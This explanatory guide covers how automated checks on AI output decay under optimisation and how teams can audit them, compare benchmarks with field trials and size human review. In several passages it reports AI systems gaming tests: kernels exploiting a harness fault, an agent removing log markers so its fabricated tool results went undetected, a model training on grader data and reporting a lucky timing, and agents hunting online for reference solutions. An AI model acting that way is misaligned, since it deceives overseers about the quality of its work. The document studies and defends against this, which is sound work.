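An estimate of f, the share of errors that a fast check catches, applies only to the kind of output the team measured it on. It no longer holds once developers *optimise against* the check, which means training a model to pass it, selecting outputs that pass or revising outputs until they pass. All three methods also favour wrong outputs that pass, so the pass rate can rise while f falls.

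In the earlier example of 100 errors, the tests and a reading of half the changes together caught 60. Suppose a round of training leaves the number of errors the same, but 20 of the 50 errors that the tests used to catch now pass. A full reading would still catch 80% of those 20, or 16, plus the 20 it already caught among the 50 that the tests originally missed. It would therefore catch 36 of the 70 errors that now pass the tests, which raises u from 0.40 to 0.51.

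| Out of 100 errors | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Caught by the tests | 50 | 30 |
| Caught by reading half of the changes | 10 | 18 |
| Total caught | 60 | 48 |
| Escaped | 40 | 52 |
| Break-even coverage | 50% | 83% |

The team now catches fewer errors than when it had no tests and engineers read every change. To catch 60% of errors again, it would have to read 83% of the changes.

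The pass rate can rise because the tests are catching fewer errors. If 30% of changes contain an error and the tests never reject a good change, a fall in detection from 50% to 30% raises the pass rate from 85% to 91%. Engineers who still read half of the changes can notice the problem, because they find 18 errors instead of 10. If the team had stopped reading changes altogether, the higher pass rate would be the only visible sign that detection had fallen.

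A lower f does not always mean that more errors escape. If training had removed 29 of the 50 errors that the tests caught and no others, f would also have dropped to about 30%, but the outputs would have been better and 40 errors would still have escaped. To tell the two situations apart, somebody has to review outputs that passed.

Selection can do the same damage without any training. Suppose that one candidate in 100 exploits a fault in the scoring and outscores every candidate that doesn't. A team that generates one candidate has a 1% chance of getting an exploit, while a team that keeps the highest-scoring of 100 has a 63% chance. Repeated revision has a more extreme effect, because an agent that keeps revising its code until the tests pass submits only code that passes. For the submitted work, f is therefore zero, even if the tests helped the agent fix earlier mistakes.

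### How quickly a check can decay

*Reward hacking* means raising a score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers optimised against one learned grader and measured quality with another. Quality rose and then fell, while the first grader's score kept rising. This happened whether they trained the model or only picked the best of many outputs. The two methods gave different curves, so a team can't use another team's results to predict when its own check will fail.

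In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tracked the decay during training. They trained a small language model to answer medical and science questions, using a model grader that marked each answer against a list of criteria. Every 25 training steps, they asked three stronger models from different companies whether the answers met the criteria that the grader had newly credited.

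With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the share of new credits that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Before training, GPT-4o-mini had agreed with the stronger models on 83% of medical judgements and had wrongly credited a criterion in only 10%. A team that tested the grader only then might well have trusted it.

The damage also appeared on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. The model's score peaked at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain. The grader's scores kept rising almost to the end, so they gave no reason to stop training. The grader made mistakes more often as training went on, but the kinds of mistake hardly changed. For example, it often gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion. A team can therefore read some early false passes to learn what most of the later ones will look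 like.

A grader can also do well on a fixed test and then fail during training. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), this happened to a small grader for maths answers. After about 450 training iterations, its scores diverged from those of the reference, GPT-4o, and the training run eventually collapsed. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* found similar decay when agents repeatedly revised code without retraining. The rate of reward hacking rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

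Some faulty checks do much less harm than others. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on this problem, includes a study in which faulty unit tests inflated the training score by 8.37 points but did not affect accuracy on problems outside the training set. In another study, the model discovered outputs that the grader wrongly accepted, 88% of them empty, and training collapsed in five of ten runs. According to the review, the outcome depends on whether the model can produce the kind of output that triggers the fault.

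### Three systems with an automated score as the main check

Sakana AI, a Japanese company, announced its AI CUDA Engineer in February 2025. The system used language models to write and repeatedly improve CUDA kernels, small programs that run calculations on Nvidia's graphics chips. An automated harness compared each kernel's answers with a reference and measured its speed. The company published about 30,000 kernels, 17,481 of which the harness had marked as correct.

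Some of Sakana AI's kernels had exploited a memory fault in the harness to avoid the correctness check. A Twitter user discovered this by testing the kernels independently. Sakana AI's staff had done a slower review of the best kernels for accuracy and signs of cheating, but missed the exploit. The company then made the harness more robust. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that outside analysts could not verify the claimed speedups and that the company admitted the system might still be cheating.

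Part of the problem was in KernelBench, the benchmark that supplied the tasks. *Kevin* (2025), which also used KernelBench to train a model, reports that the harness ran the reference program just before the kernel under test. The kernel could then receive memory that still held the right answer and pass after doing only part of the calculation. Running the kernel before the reference program fixed this.

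Lange, Sun and colleagues at Sakana AI later measured how much such weaknesses mattered. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), they ran a revised system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13 times. The average fell to 1.49 times when they excluded tasks with flaws such as an inefficient reference program. One kernel was 124 times faster because the task's last steps always gave the same answer, so the kernel could skip the calculation. Its output was correct, but the speedup was useless outside that task.

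The second system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, rewrites its own code. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with one coding agent, had it produce modified versions of itself and kept the working ones in an archive. Benchmark scores influenced which versions the system modified next.

In a side experiment, researchers tried to stop the agent from inventing the results of tools it had never run, such as a report that all tests had passed. Genuine tool use left special markers in the log, and the score dropped if the model copied those markers into its own text. One agent got a perfect score after only two modifications by removing the markers, so the check could no longer detect the results it was still inventing.

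The researchers were able to trace the perfect score to a specific change in the agent's code because the archive preserved every change for people to review. They had hidden the checking code from the agent, which made gaming rarer but didn't prevent it. The agent with the second-highest score had made real progress on the problem, so going by score alone would have led them to choose the wrong agent.

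The main experiment's gains transferred better when re-tested on a different benchmark. The agent developed on SWE-bench Verified raised its score there from 20% to 50%. It also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which hadn't been used in its development, compared with 14.2% for the original agent. An agent developed on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench Verified, up from 20%. The improvements were therefore at least partly real. The second agent's smaller gain doesn't prove that it gamed Polyglot, because the two benchmarks involve different kinds of work.

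In the third case, the developer was already looking for cheating. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes two new exploits in automated tests of AI research ability. In a test of how much the model could speed up training, the model moved the work outside the timed part. In a forecasting test, it found the data the grader would use and trained on it.

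Anthropic checks the transcripts of all its test runs for cheating and other problems. It excluded the affected runs, and people validated every run that achieved a top score. The company did not use these tests to decide whether the model could greatly accelerate AI research. Recent models had passed nearly all the thresholds, so a good score was no longer very informative. It based that decision mainly on how the model performed in employees' daily work, which takes much longer to assess.

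The same report describes a model that improved its score without exploiting a fault in the test. After optimising a program's speed, it ran about 160 more experiments, mostly on identical code, to get a lucky measurement. It recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although it had noted a stable median of about 7.58. Anthropic used Claude to search internal reports for examples like this, and people vetted them. A team can guard against lucky results by timing the winning version again and reporting only the new measurements.

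### How to re-test the check

A re-test has to use new outputs, because training changes which mistakes a model makes. Even without deliberate optimisation, a new model can produce different false passes, as METR's maintainer study found. The team can follow these steps:

1. Before optimisation begins, set aside *held-out checks*, which nobody uses to train models, choose outputs or guide revisions. Agents should have no access to them.
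2. After each training round, or after a change in how agents select and revise their work, run the old and new versions on the same tasks. Review outputs that now pass where the old version's output failed.
3. Draw a fresh *audit sample*, a random selection of outputs that includes ones the fast check passed, and give it full slow review. Use the results to estimate f and u again.
4. Plot the fast check's score, the held-out score and the slow review's verdicts over time.
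5. Recalculate the break-even coverage. If it has risen above current coverage, increase slow review or go back to an earlier version.

The second step gives a quick warning because it focuses on the outputs that the check is most likely to have wrongly passed. In the example, 850 of 1,000 changes passed before training and 910 passed after. If all of the original 850 still pass, the 60 new passes are all wrong, and reviewing even ten of them would expose the problem. In practice some new passes would be real improvements, but the share that are wrong is still informative. Mahmoud and colleagues used the same idea when they examined only newly credited criteria.

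A team can't estimate f from new passes, because these leave out errors that already passed before training. Estimating f requires the audit sample, which may have to be large. In the example, the share of passing changes that are wrong rises from about 18% to 23%. A team would need to review roughly 860 passing changes from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise. With 100 from each, it could reliably detect only a rise to about 35% or more. A small sample that shows no rise is therefore weak evidence that the check still works.

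The clearest warning is a fast score that rises while an independent score falls. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses this as its signal of over-optimisation, but notes that an exploit can also be present from the start or raise the score without lowering quality. It recommends reporting how much the gap between the scores has changed. If a benchmark gives 80% and experts give 60% before training, the 20-point gap may only mean that the experts are stricter. If the gap later grows to 30 points and the experts haven't changed their standards, the benchmark has become less reliable.

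Some problems can be detected before training starts. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained models to give the reasons behind decisions about access rights, a task where software can calculate exactly which reasons are correct. One lenient check let models pad their answers with extra reasons. The score from this check ended at 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. An audit of the checks, combined with a short pilot run, predicted the kind of failure each check would produce.

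### When stronger or hidden tests restore detection

A team could improve its tests instead of bringing back slow review. In the example, if new tests caught the 20 errors that had begun to pass, f would return to 0.50 and the break-even coverage to 50%.

Mahmoud and colleagues had good results when they replaced GPT-4o-mini with a better grader, GPT-OSS-120B. The stronger models then rejected 15% to 21% of new credits in medicine and 19% to 28% in science, with no upward trend, and the model's HealthBench score kept improving until the end of training. The better grader cost substantially more to run, but a team could still use it on every output.

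However, a grader can only apply the criteria it has. Even with the stronger grader, judges who used the criteria preferred the trained model's answers, while judges who assessed overall quality without them preferred the original model's. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. All the judges were AI models, so human experts might have judged the answers differently.

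Hidden tests can detect more than visible ones if they check how the parts of a program work together. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests checked one feature at a time. The hidden tests combined those features without adding any requirements, and a reference solution passed both sets.

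The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but scored much lower on the held-out ones. For Claude Code, the gap was 43 to 48 points, depending on how it searched for solutions. The largest gaps grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only a fifth of the variation. One agent had written a 2,900-line "compiler" that memorised the test inputs. Other failures were ordinary mistakes, such as features that did not share data properly, so the gap doesn't measure only cheating. Giving agents more attempts did not reliably close the gap.

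If developers use hidden test results to choose between versions, they start optimising against the hidden tests too. Using the results to decide when to stop training has a milder version of this effect, so the final assessment needs another set of tests. It may also help to use separate signals for guiding work and for selection. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a system that used different signals to guide each agent's work and to choose between agents. On a type of task that the selection benchmark did not include, the rate of reward hacking fell from 55% for the first agent to 32% for a later one. There were only 38 test cases, and the researchers could not tell which changes caused the improvement, but the result suggests that optimisation does not have to make gaming worse.

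Hidden tests also fail if an agent can find the answers elsewhere. At Poolside, an AI company, a model in training gained 20% on SWE-Bench Pro over a weekend and reached about 64%. According to *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026), the team became suspicious because the model's scores on other benchmarks had not risen similarly. The agent had found the reference solutions in the project's saved history.

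The team removed that history, but a review of sample runs showed agents searching GitHub for the solutions. Blocking GitHub helped, but agents then searched web archives and package registries. Cutting off the internet wasn't practical because many tasks need it, and looking things up is part of the ability developers want to measure. Telling agents not to cheat reduced the behaviour but didn't end it. Poolside is also building model graders to detect cheating, but these check only for known methods, so it plans to keep having people and AI agents review samples to find new ones.

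## Deciding whether benchmark results can replace field trials

Benchmark scores can be a poor guide to how an AI system works in use, even when nobody has optimised against the benchmark. Most benchmarks give a model a complete, clearly written problem and mark its answer. A field trial gives the system to the people who would use it, or to people like them, and compares how they do with and without it.

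A field trial covers several things that a benchmark usually leaves out. Real users forget details or don't know which ones matter. They spend time reading the system's answer and then fixing it or starting again. They ignore some good advice and follow some bad advice. Some consequences also appear only later, as when a patient comes back a week after a missed diagnosis.

Before dropping a trial, a team should ask four questions:

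- Are the users the same? A beginner asks different questions from an expert and is less likely to notice a wrong answer.
- Are the tasks the same, including how much background the user supplies?
- Is the success criterion the same? On SWE-bench Verified it was not, since maintainers would have rejected many of the changes that passed the tests.
- Have the benchmark's results matched those of earlier trials?

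A good record on the last question can outweigh doubts about the others, but establishing one takes more trials than most teams have run. Suppose the version with the higher benchmark score also did better with users in all five of a team's trials. Luck alone would produce this only 3% of the time, but the team can be 95% confident only that the higher-scoring version is better at least 55% of the time. Ten matches out of ten would raise that lower limit to 74%, and 20 out of 20 would raise it to 86%.

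### Good medical answers that did not reach the user

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared what models could do alone with what people could do with a model's help. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and agreed on the best response to each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

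The researchers then asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine having the symptoms, decide what to do and name the conditions they had considered. They randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever that person would normally use at home, which was usually a search engine or a trusted health website.

Given the full text of a scenario, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, and the control group's odds of doing so were 1.76 times theirs. The models alone chose the best response in 56.3% of cases, while people using them did so in less than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

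Some of the loss occurred because users left out information. A relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. More was lost when users chose among the models' suggestions, only about a third of which were correct. Users named a relevant condition about half as often as the models mentioned one.

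The models' scores alone did not show which one would work best with people. Llama 3 scored highest on its own, at 99.2%, and Command R+ scored lowest, at 90.8%. In conversation, Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often, although the differences between models were small enough to be due to chance.

Bean and colleagues also tried two cheaper substitutes for human participants. The first was MedQA, a benchmark of questions from medical licensing exams. On questions about the same conditions, models sometimes scored above 80% where their users scored below 20%. The second was a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but they found different scenarios easy than people did. A team can compare its own simulated users with real ones in the same way before relying on them.

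The participants were not ill, and the models date from 2024. A current model might get the missing details by asking better questions. Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether higher benchmark scores would lead to better results with real users.

### Biology benchmarks and novices in a laboratory

AI developers use biology benchmarks to judge whether a model could help an untrained person do something dangerous. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that the test excludes explicitly hazardous material and measures relevant knowledge rather than the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. Human experts scored only 21.1% on the test's text-only questions. By 2025, frontier models were outperforming experts on several such benchmarks.

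Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether that knowledge helped people in the laboratory. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use the internet but no language models. The others could also use frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which the researchers chose for their benchmark results. Only 5.2% of the people with models completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

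Hong and colleagues suggest that novices could not tell when an answer was wrong or did not know what to ask next. The models often got details wrong in one of the core tasks. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn from a demonstration.

The models may still have helped. People who had them got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all five tasks, the researchers estimated that access to models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial's designers had expected 19% of people to complete the core tasks without models and 40% with them, but so few people in either group succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

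The benchmarks seem to have overstated how much the models would help a novice. For a dangerous ability, this is the safer kind of mistake, because a developer who relied on the benchmarks would add safeguards earlier than necessary. A high score can therefore justify precautions without a trial. Removing precautions because of this trial would be much riskier, since the trial could not rule out a moderate effect and newer models may help more.

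### Models with similar scores can differ at work

Companies also use benchmarks to choose between models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, November 2026) compared six recent models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI's staff. Epoch AI graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch AI's benchmark index, but Fable averaged 82% on the staff's tasks and Astra averaged 65%. No model met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

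The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes a similar mismatch in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The two models tied on another index at comparable settings, but users' feedback on Astra was mostly negative. Mowshowitz mainly complains that Astra can solve very hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. People who post their reactions are not a random sample of users, so their feedback is weaker evidence than Epoch AI's grades.

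One organisation's tasks may not resemble another's, so the 17-point gap is not a general measure of the two models. Other organisations can reuse the method more easily than the result. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* had earlier proposed picking tasks that people regularly do at work, trying AI on them and repeating the exercise as models improve. A small company could do this in a few days, far faster than a field trial, but it would not learn how other employees use the model or what happens to the work afterwards.

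A benchmark can be based on real work and still test the wrong tasks. GDPval, which OpenAI released in autumn 2025, compares AI models' work with that of experienced professionals. Experts judged 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's results to be at least as good as the professional's. In the Remote Labor Index, released around the same time, AI work also had to be at least as good as a professional's to succeed, but the best agent succeeded on only 2.5% of projects. GDPval's tasks come with full instructions and mostly involve office work, while the Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects, including architecture, 3D design and video.

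Scores on the Remote Labor Index have since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

### How review and rework reduce a speed advantage

When OpenAI announced GDPval, it said frontier models could complete the benchmark's tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. As Lijo points out, that figure counts only the model's running time. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) also estimates the time an expert would spend checking the model's work and redoing it where necessary.

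The calculation uses four quantities. An expert takes H = 404 minutes to do an average task unaided and R = 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. GPT-5 takes about M = 4.5 minutes to produce one, and graders preferred its work to the expert's in a share w = 39% of cases. If the expert reviews one attempt and does the whole task by hand whenever that attempt is not better, the expected time is

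M + R + (1 − w)H = 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

This is only 1.12 times faster than working unaided. If the expert keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough, the figure is 1.39. The results for four OpenAI models were:

| Model | Preferred to the expert's work | Speed advantage, model time only | With one attempt, review and rework | With repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
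| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 times | 0.87 times | 0.46 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 times | 1.08 times | 1.28 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 times | 1.12 times | 1.39 times |

GPT-4o was the fastest model, but experts would have spent more time using it than working without it. A model saves time in this calculation only if w is greater than (M + R)/H, which is about 28% at GPT-5's speed. Better models will save more, but Lijo calculates that even a perfect model as fast as GPT-5 could make the work only 3.56 times faster if experts still spent 109 minutes reviewing each result. Any further speedup would require quicker or less frequent review.

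The estimate is unfavorable to the models in some ways. It counts an attempt as a failure whenever the expert's version was better, but graders most often described GPT-5's losing attempts as acceptable. It also assumes that the expert redoes a failed task from scratch, when a small correction might be enough.

In other ways the estimate is generous, because it assumes that the reviewer catches every bad result and that the model receives full instructions. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. The estimate also leaves out the damage from catastrophic mistakes. Graders classed about 3% of GPT-5's losing attempts as catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice that would cause injury. Trying the model once per task saves an average of 44 minutes. If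 one catastrophic error in every 100 tasks gets past the reviewer, that saving disappears once such an error does damage equal to more than about 73 hours of work.

All these figures are calculations, because nobody measured professionals using GPT-5 in their jobs. OpenAI now has an internal follow-up, GDPval v2, with longer assignments in consulting, finance and design, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Longer assignments should be closer to real projects, but a trial would still have to measure review and repair time.

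### The case for not waiting for a trial

Field trials can take so long that the system tested is obsolete by the time the results arrive, and they can be too small to answer the question. Even a large, carefully designed trial in Kenya had both problems.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) studied 9,691 patients at 16 clinics. The clinics rely on clinical officers, practitioners with three years of training who often work without a doctor to consult. The researchers randomly gave about half of the 103 officers an assistant based on GPT-4o and built into the patient records system.

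Expert reviewers found that officers with the assistant wrote better notes, with 1.74 times the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the assistant, compared with 2.0% of other patients. After adjusting for differences between officers and clinics, the researchers estimated that the assistant reduced the odds of failure by 23%, though the 95% interval ran from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase.

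The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, but its best estimate was only five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. By a standard calculation, reliably detecting a reduction of that size would take more than 30,000 patients. Agweyu and colleagues say that modest differences in rarer events, such as deaths and hospital admissions, might require more than 100,000. Patients enrolled between April and July 2025, but the results came out in June 2026, when much better models were available.

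A team that demanded this kind of proof for every update would always be testing an old model. Delay also does harm if the new system would have helped people. In Kenya the model cost about four cents per patient, and the researchers found no sign that it was unsafe, although they could not rule out rare harms.

Old trials can still help a team decide what to test next. The Kenyan assistant showed a red alert when it judged that something was seriously wrong. Experts rated the advice safe and appropriate in about 92% of 1,000 such cases, but officers followed it fully in only about 20%. The experts considered officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice justified in just 28% of cases. Bean and colleagues also found that good advice often went unused. A team with a newer model could run a short trial that measures only whether users act on correct advice, without waiting to see how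 thousands of patients fare.

Some tests predict performance in use, as in hurricane forecasting. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026) reports that the three-day forecasts from Google DeepMind's model are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. The model's advantage held up during the 2026 season. Michael Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026) found that by 6 September it had predicted storms' paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days. It predicted storms' strength about as well as the official forecasts did.

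Hurricane forecasting suits this kind of testing because the test and the job are nearly the same. In both, the model predicts a storm's path, and the prediction is compared with the path the storm took. Nobody has to describe the problem to the model in their own words, and each forecast can be checked within days. The centre's forecasters still make the official forecast, so a bad prediction does not go straight to the public. But forecast accuracy doesn't show whether people evacuate in time, so a team would need a different study to claim that benefit.

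Users can benefit from a model's medical knowledge when they know how to use it. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a trial of 68 students in which those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without. Medical students may know which symptoms to mention and which suggestions to take seriously, which could explain why they gained so much more than the public did in Bean and colleagues' study. The trial used set cases, so it shows better diagnosis in those cases but not whether patients would benefit.

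### Full trial, staged release or benchmark alone

A full trial is worth running when a mistake could do serious or lasting harm and the users or tasks differ from those in the benchmark. A medical chatbot for the public meets both conditions. The team also needs to be able to recruit enough people. If the smallest effect that matters would take 100,000 patients to detect, a trial of 5,000 is unlikely to settle the question. Before starting, the team should estimate how often people succeed without the system, ideally from a pilot, because a wrong guess weakened the laboratory trial.

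A *staged release* gives the system to a small share of users first and expands only if the results are acceptable. It can replace a full trial when failures appear quickly and the team can undo them, as with most changes to a writing assistant. The team should decide in advance which results would stop the expansion. It should also choose the first users at random, which makes the release an A/B test. OpenAI uses A/B tests before updating its models. Reviewers should also examine an audit sample of the results.

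Rare harms are hard to detect in a small release. In Kenya, an independent safety board reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients. The whole trial had 33 deaths and hospital admissions among 9,691 patients, so the board would have expected only three or four by then, across both groups. With so few events, it could have noticed a disastrous increase in risk but not a doubling. If a team releases a system to 1,000 people and sees no serious incidents, it can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 0.3%.

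Relying on a benchmark alone makes sense when the test closely matches the job and the team will soon find out if the system is wrong. It is also reasonable for a minor update to a system that has already been through a field trial, if the users and tasks are unchanged and the benchmark has a good record of matching trial results. A benchmark may also be enough for a low-stakes choice between two models, though trying both on a few real tasks takes little effort and could reveal a gap like the one Epoch AI found.

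## Choosing how much slow review to keep

Slow review catches errors and shows a team whether its fast check still works. Break-even coverage accounts only for the caught errors, so a team whose break-even coverage is zero may still need some slow review to notice if the fast check gets worse.

### What it takes to justify stopping

Before a team stops slow review for some kind of work, it should show that few of the items that pass the fast check are wrong. It can test this by giving full slow review to a random sample of n passing items. If a share p of passing items are wrong, the chance that the sample contains no wrong items is (1 − p)^n, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if the review finds no errors, the team can be 95% confident that the error rate among passing items is below about 3/n.

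*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule of three to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of operations without a death or complication. Under this rule, 50 operations without complications rule out only complication rates above about 6%. Similarly, a team needs about 300 audits without finding an error to claim an error rate below 1%, and about 3,000 to claim one below 0.1%.

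The team should set the sample size in advance. If it restarts the count whenever it finds an error, it will eventually get 300 clean audits in a row even if the error rate is too high. At an error rate of exactly 1%, this takes about 1,940 audits on average. A team that expects to find an occasional error can plan a larger sample instead. Finding at most one error in 473 audits supports the same claim, as does finding at most two in 628.

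The team has a good chance of proving that the error rate is below the limit only if the real rate is well below it. If the real rate is 0.5%, there is only a 22% chance that 300 audits will all be clean. At 0.1%, the chance is 74%.

Clean audits are weaker evidence when reviewers miss errors. If reviewers catch only 40% of the errors that the fast check missed, 300 clean audits show only that the error rate is below about 2.5%, and the team would need 750 to show that it is below 1%.

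The number of audits a team needs does not depend on how much work it produces, so large organisations can do them more easily. At ten minutes each, 300 audits take 50 hours, about 1% of the time it would take to read a single day's changes at Anthropic. A team that merges 20 changes a week would need 15 weeks to collect 300, and it may have switched to a new model by then. The result applies only to the model, kind of task and fast check that the team sampled, so the team needs a new sample when any of them changes.

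Whether 1% is low enough depends on the error rate below which checking costs more than it saves. In Lijo's example, that rate was 0.85%. Even below the threshold, a few audits are worth keeping to detect a rise in errors. A team that audits ten random items a week will find the first error after about two weeks on average if the error rate jumps to 5%, but after about ten weeks if it rises only to 1%.

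### Letting errors set the amount of review

Instead of choosing between full review and none, a team can let recent results decide how much it reviews. Harold Dodge, one of the founders of statistical quality control, published such a rule for factories in 1943. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, describes how it works:

1. Inspect every item until i items in a row have no defect.
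2. Then inspect only a fraction f of the items, chosen without bias.
3. On finding a defect, return immediately to inspecting everything.

If a share p of items are defective, the average fraction that inspectors examine in the long run is

F = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i)

Suppose a software team reviews every change until 50 in a row are clean, then reviews a random 10% of changes until it finds an error and returns to full review. If 2% of changes contain an error, each period of full review lasts about 87 changes on average, and each sampling period lasts about 500, of which the team reviews 50. The team therefore reviews about 137 of every 587 changes, or 23%. If 10% of changes contain an error, runs of 50 clean changes are so rare that the team reviews 96% of its changes.

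A share 1 − F of changes go unreviewed, so if the team fixes every error it finds, the share of changes that still contain an error is p(1 − F):

| Changes that contain an error | Changes reviewed | Changes that still contain an error afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 12% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 16% | 0.8% |
| 2% | 23% | 1.5% |
| 4% | 46% | 2.2% |
| 5% | 59% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 96% | 0.4% |

The last column never rises above about 2.2%, whatever the original error rate, because few errors can get past review when errors are rare, and the team reviews nearly everything when they are common. Dodge's plan is a good safeguard against fast checks gradually replacing slow review after a good record, because the team has agreed beforehand what will bring full review back.

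The 2.2% ceiling depends on statistical control, which Derman, Johns and Lieberman (1959) define in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control* as a constant probability that an item is defective, with each item independent of the others. AI-written code can easily violate both conditions, since an agent that misunderstands a requirement may repeat the mistake in a dozen changes.

Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that without statistical control the plan still guarantees a ceiling, though a different one. Hryniewicz gives this ceiling as (1 − f)/(1 + if), which is 15% for the team in the example. The team would reach 15% only if quality dropped exactly when review became lighter. A milder version of this could happen if developers held back risky changes until their team was only sampling.

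The error rate is more likely to jump suddenly, for example after a model update. While the team is sampling, each error has a 10% chance of being in a reviewed change, so on average nine errors will escape before the team catches one and returns to full review, however high the new rate is. The team can avoid this by restarting full review whenever it changes the model.

Dodge also assumed that inspectors find every defect in the items they examine. *Short-Run Contexts and Imperfect Testing for Continuous Sampling Plans* (Rodriguez, 2019) tested this assumption on simulated batches of 3,200 items, 64 of them defective. Inspectors checked everything until 100 items in a row had passed, then checked one item in five. With perfect inspection, they examined 67% of items, and 0.66% of the batch reached the customer with a defect. When inspectors caught only 80% of the defects in the items they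 examined, they examined 58% of items, and 1.07% of the batch reached the customer with a defect. Inspectors pass the defects they miss, so worse inspection produces longer runs of passes and therefore fewer checks.

The effect is much larger when reviewers miss more. Suppose the software team's reviewers catch 40% of errors and 10% of changes contain one. The team would then review 46% of its changes instead of 96%, and 8.2% of changes would still contain an error instead of 0.4%. A team should therefore run a planted-error test before it relies on Dodge's plan.

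Frequent switches between full review and sampling are also hard to organise. In a later version by Dodge and Torrey, full inspection resumes only if a second defect turns up soon after the first. This tolerates isolated mistakes but reacts more slowly when quality drops. An industrial standard, *Standard Practice for Single- and Multi-Level Continuous Sampling*, covers both versions. A software team could apply the plan separately to each kind of change, so that a long run of harmless documentation edits does not reduce review of payment code.

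### Random audits and aimed review

Reviewers can find more errors by choosing items that are likely to be wrong, such as large changes, code that handles money, or outputs that a model grader scored close to its pass mark. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) measured how much this kind of selection helps in safety testing.

In one study, researchers gave 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark, to two small open models and collected five responses to each. A prompt that produces five safe responses may still produce an unsafe one later, so they trained a program on these first results to rank such prompts by risk. They then collected 150 new responses to each prompt. For one model, Qwen 2.5 7B, 4,923 prompts had produced no unsafe response in the first round, but 790 of them produced at least one in the second. The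 tenth of prompts ranked riskiest contained 201 of those 790, or 25.4%, compared with the 10% expected from random selection. For the other model, Gemma 3n E4B, the figure was 18.7%.

For Qwen, a much simpler rule did nearly as well as the trained program: picking the prompts closest in meaning to ones that had already failed found 2.4 times as many failures as random selection, compared with 2.5 times for the program. However, picking the longest prompts found fewer failures than random selection. A team can therefore be wrong about what is risky, so it should compare the results of aimed review with a random sample.

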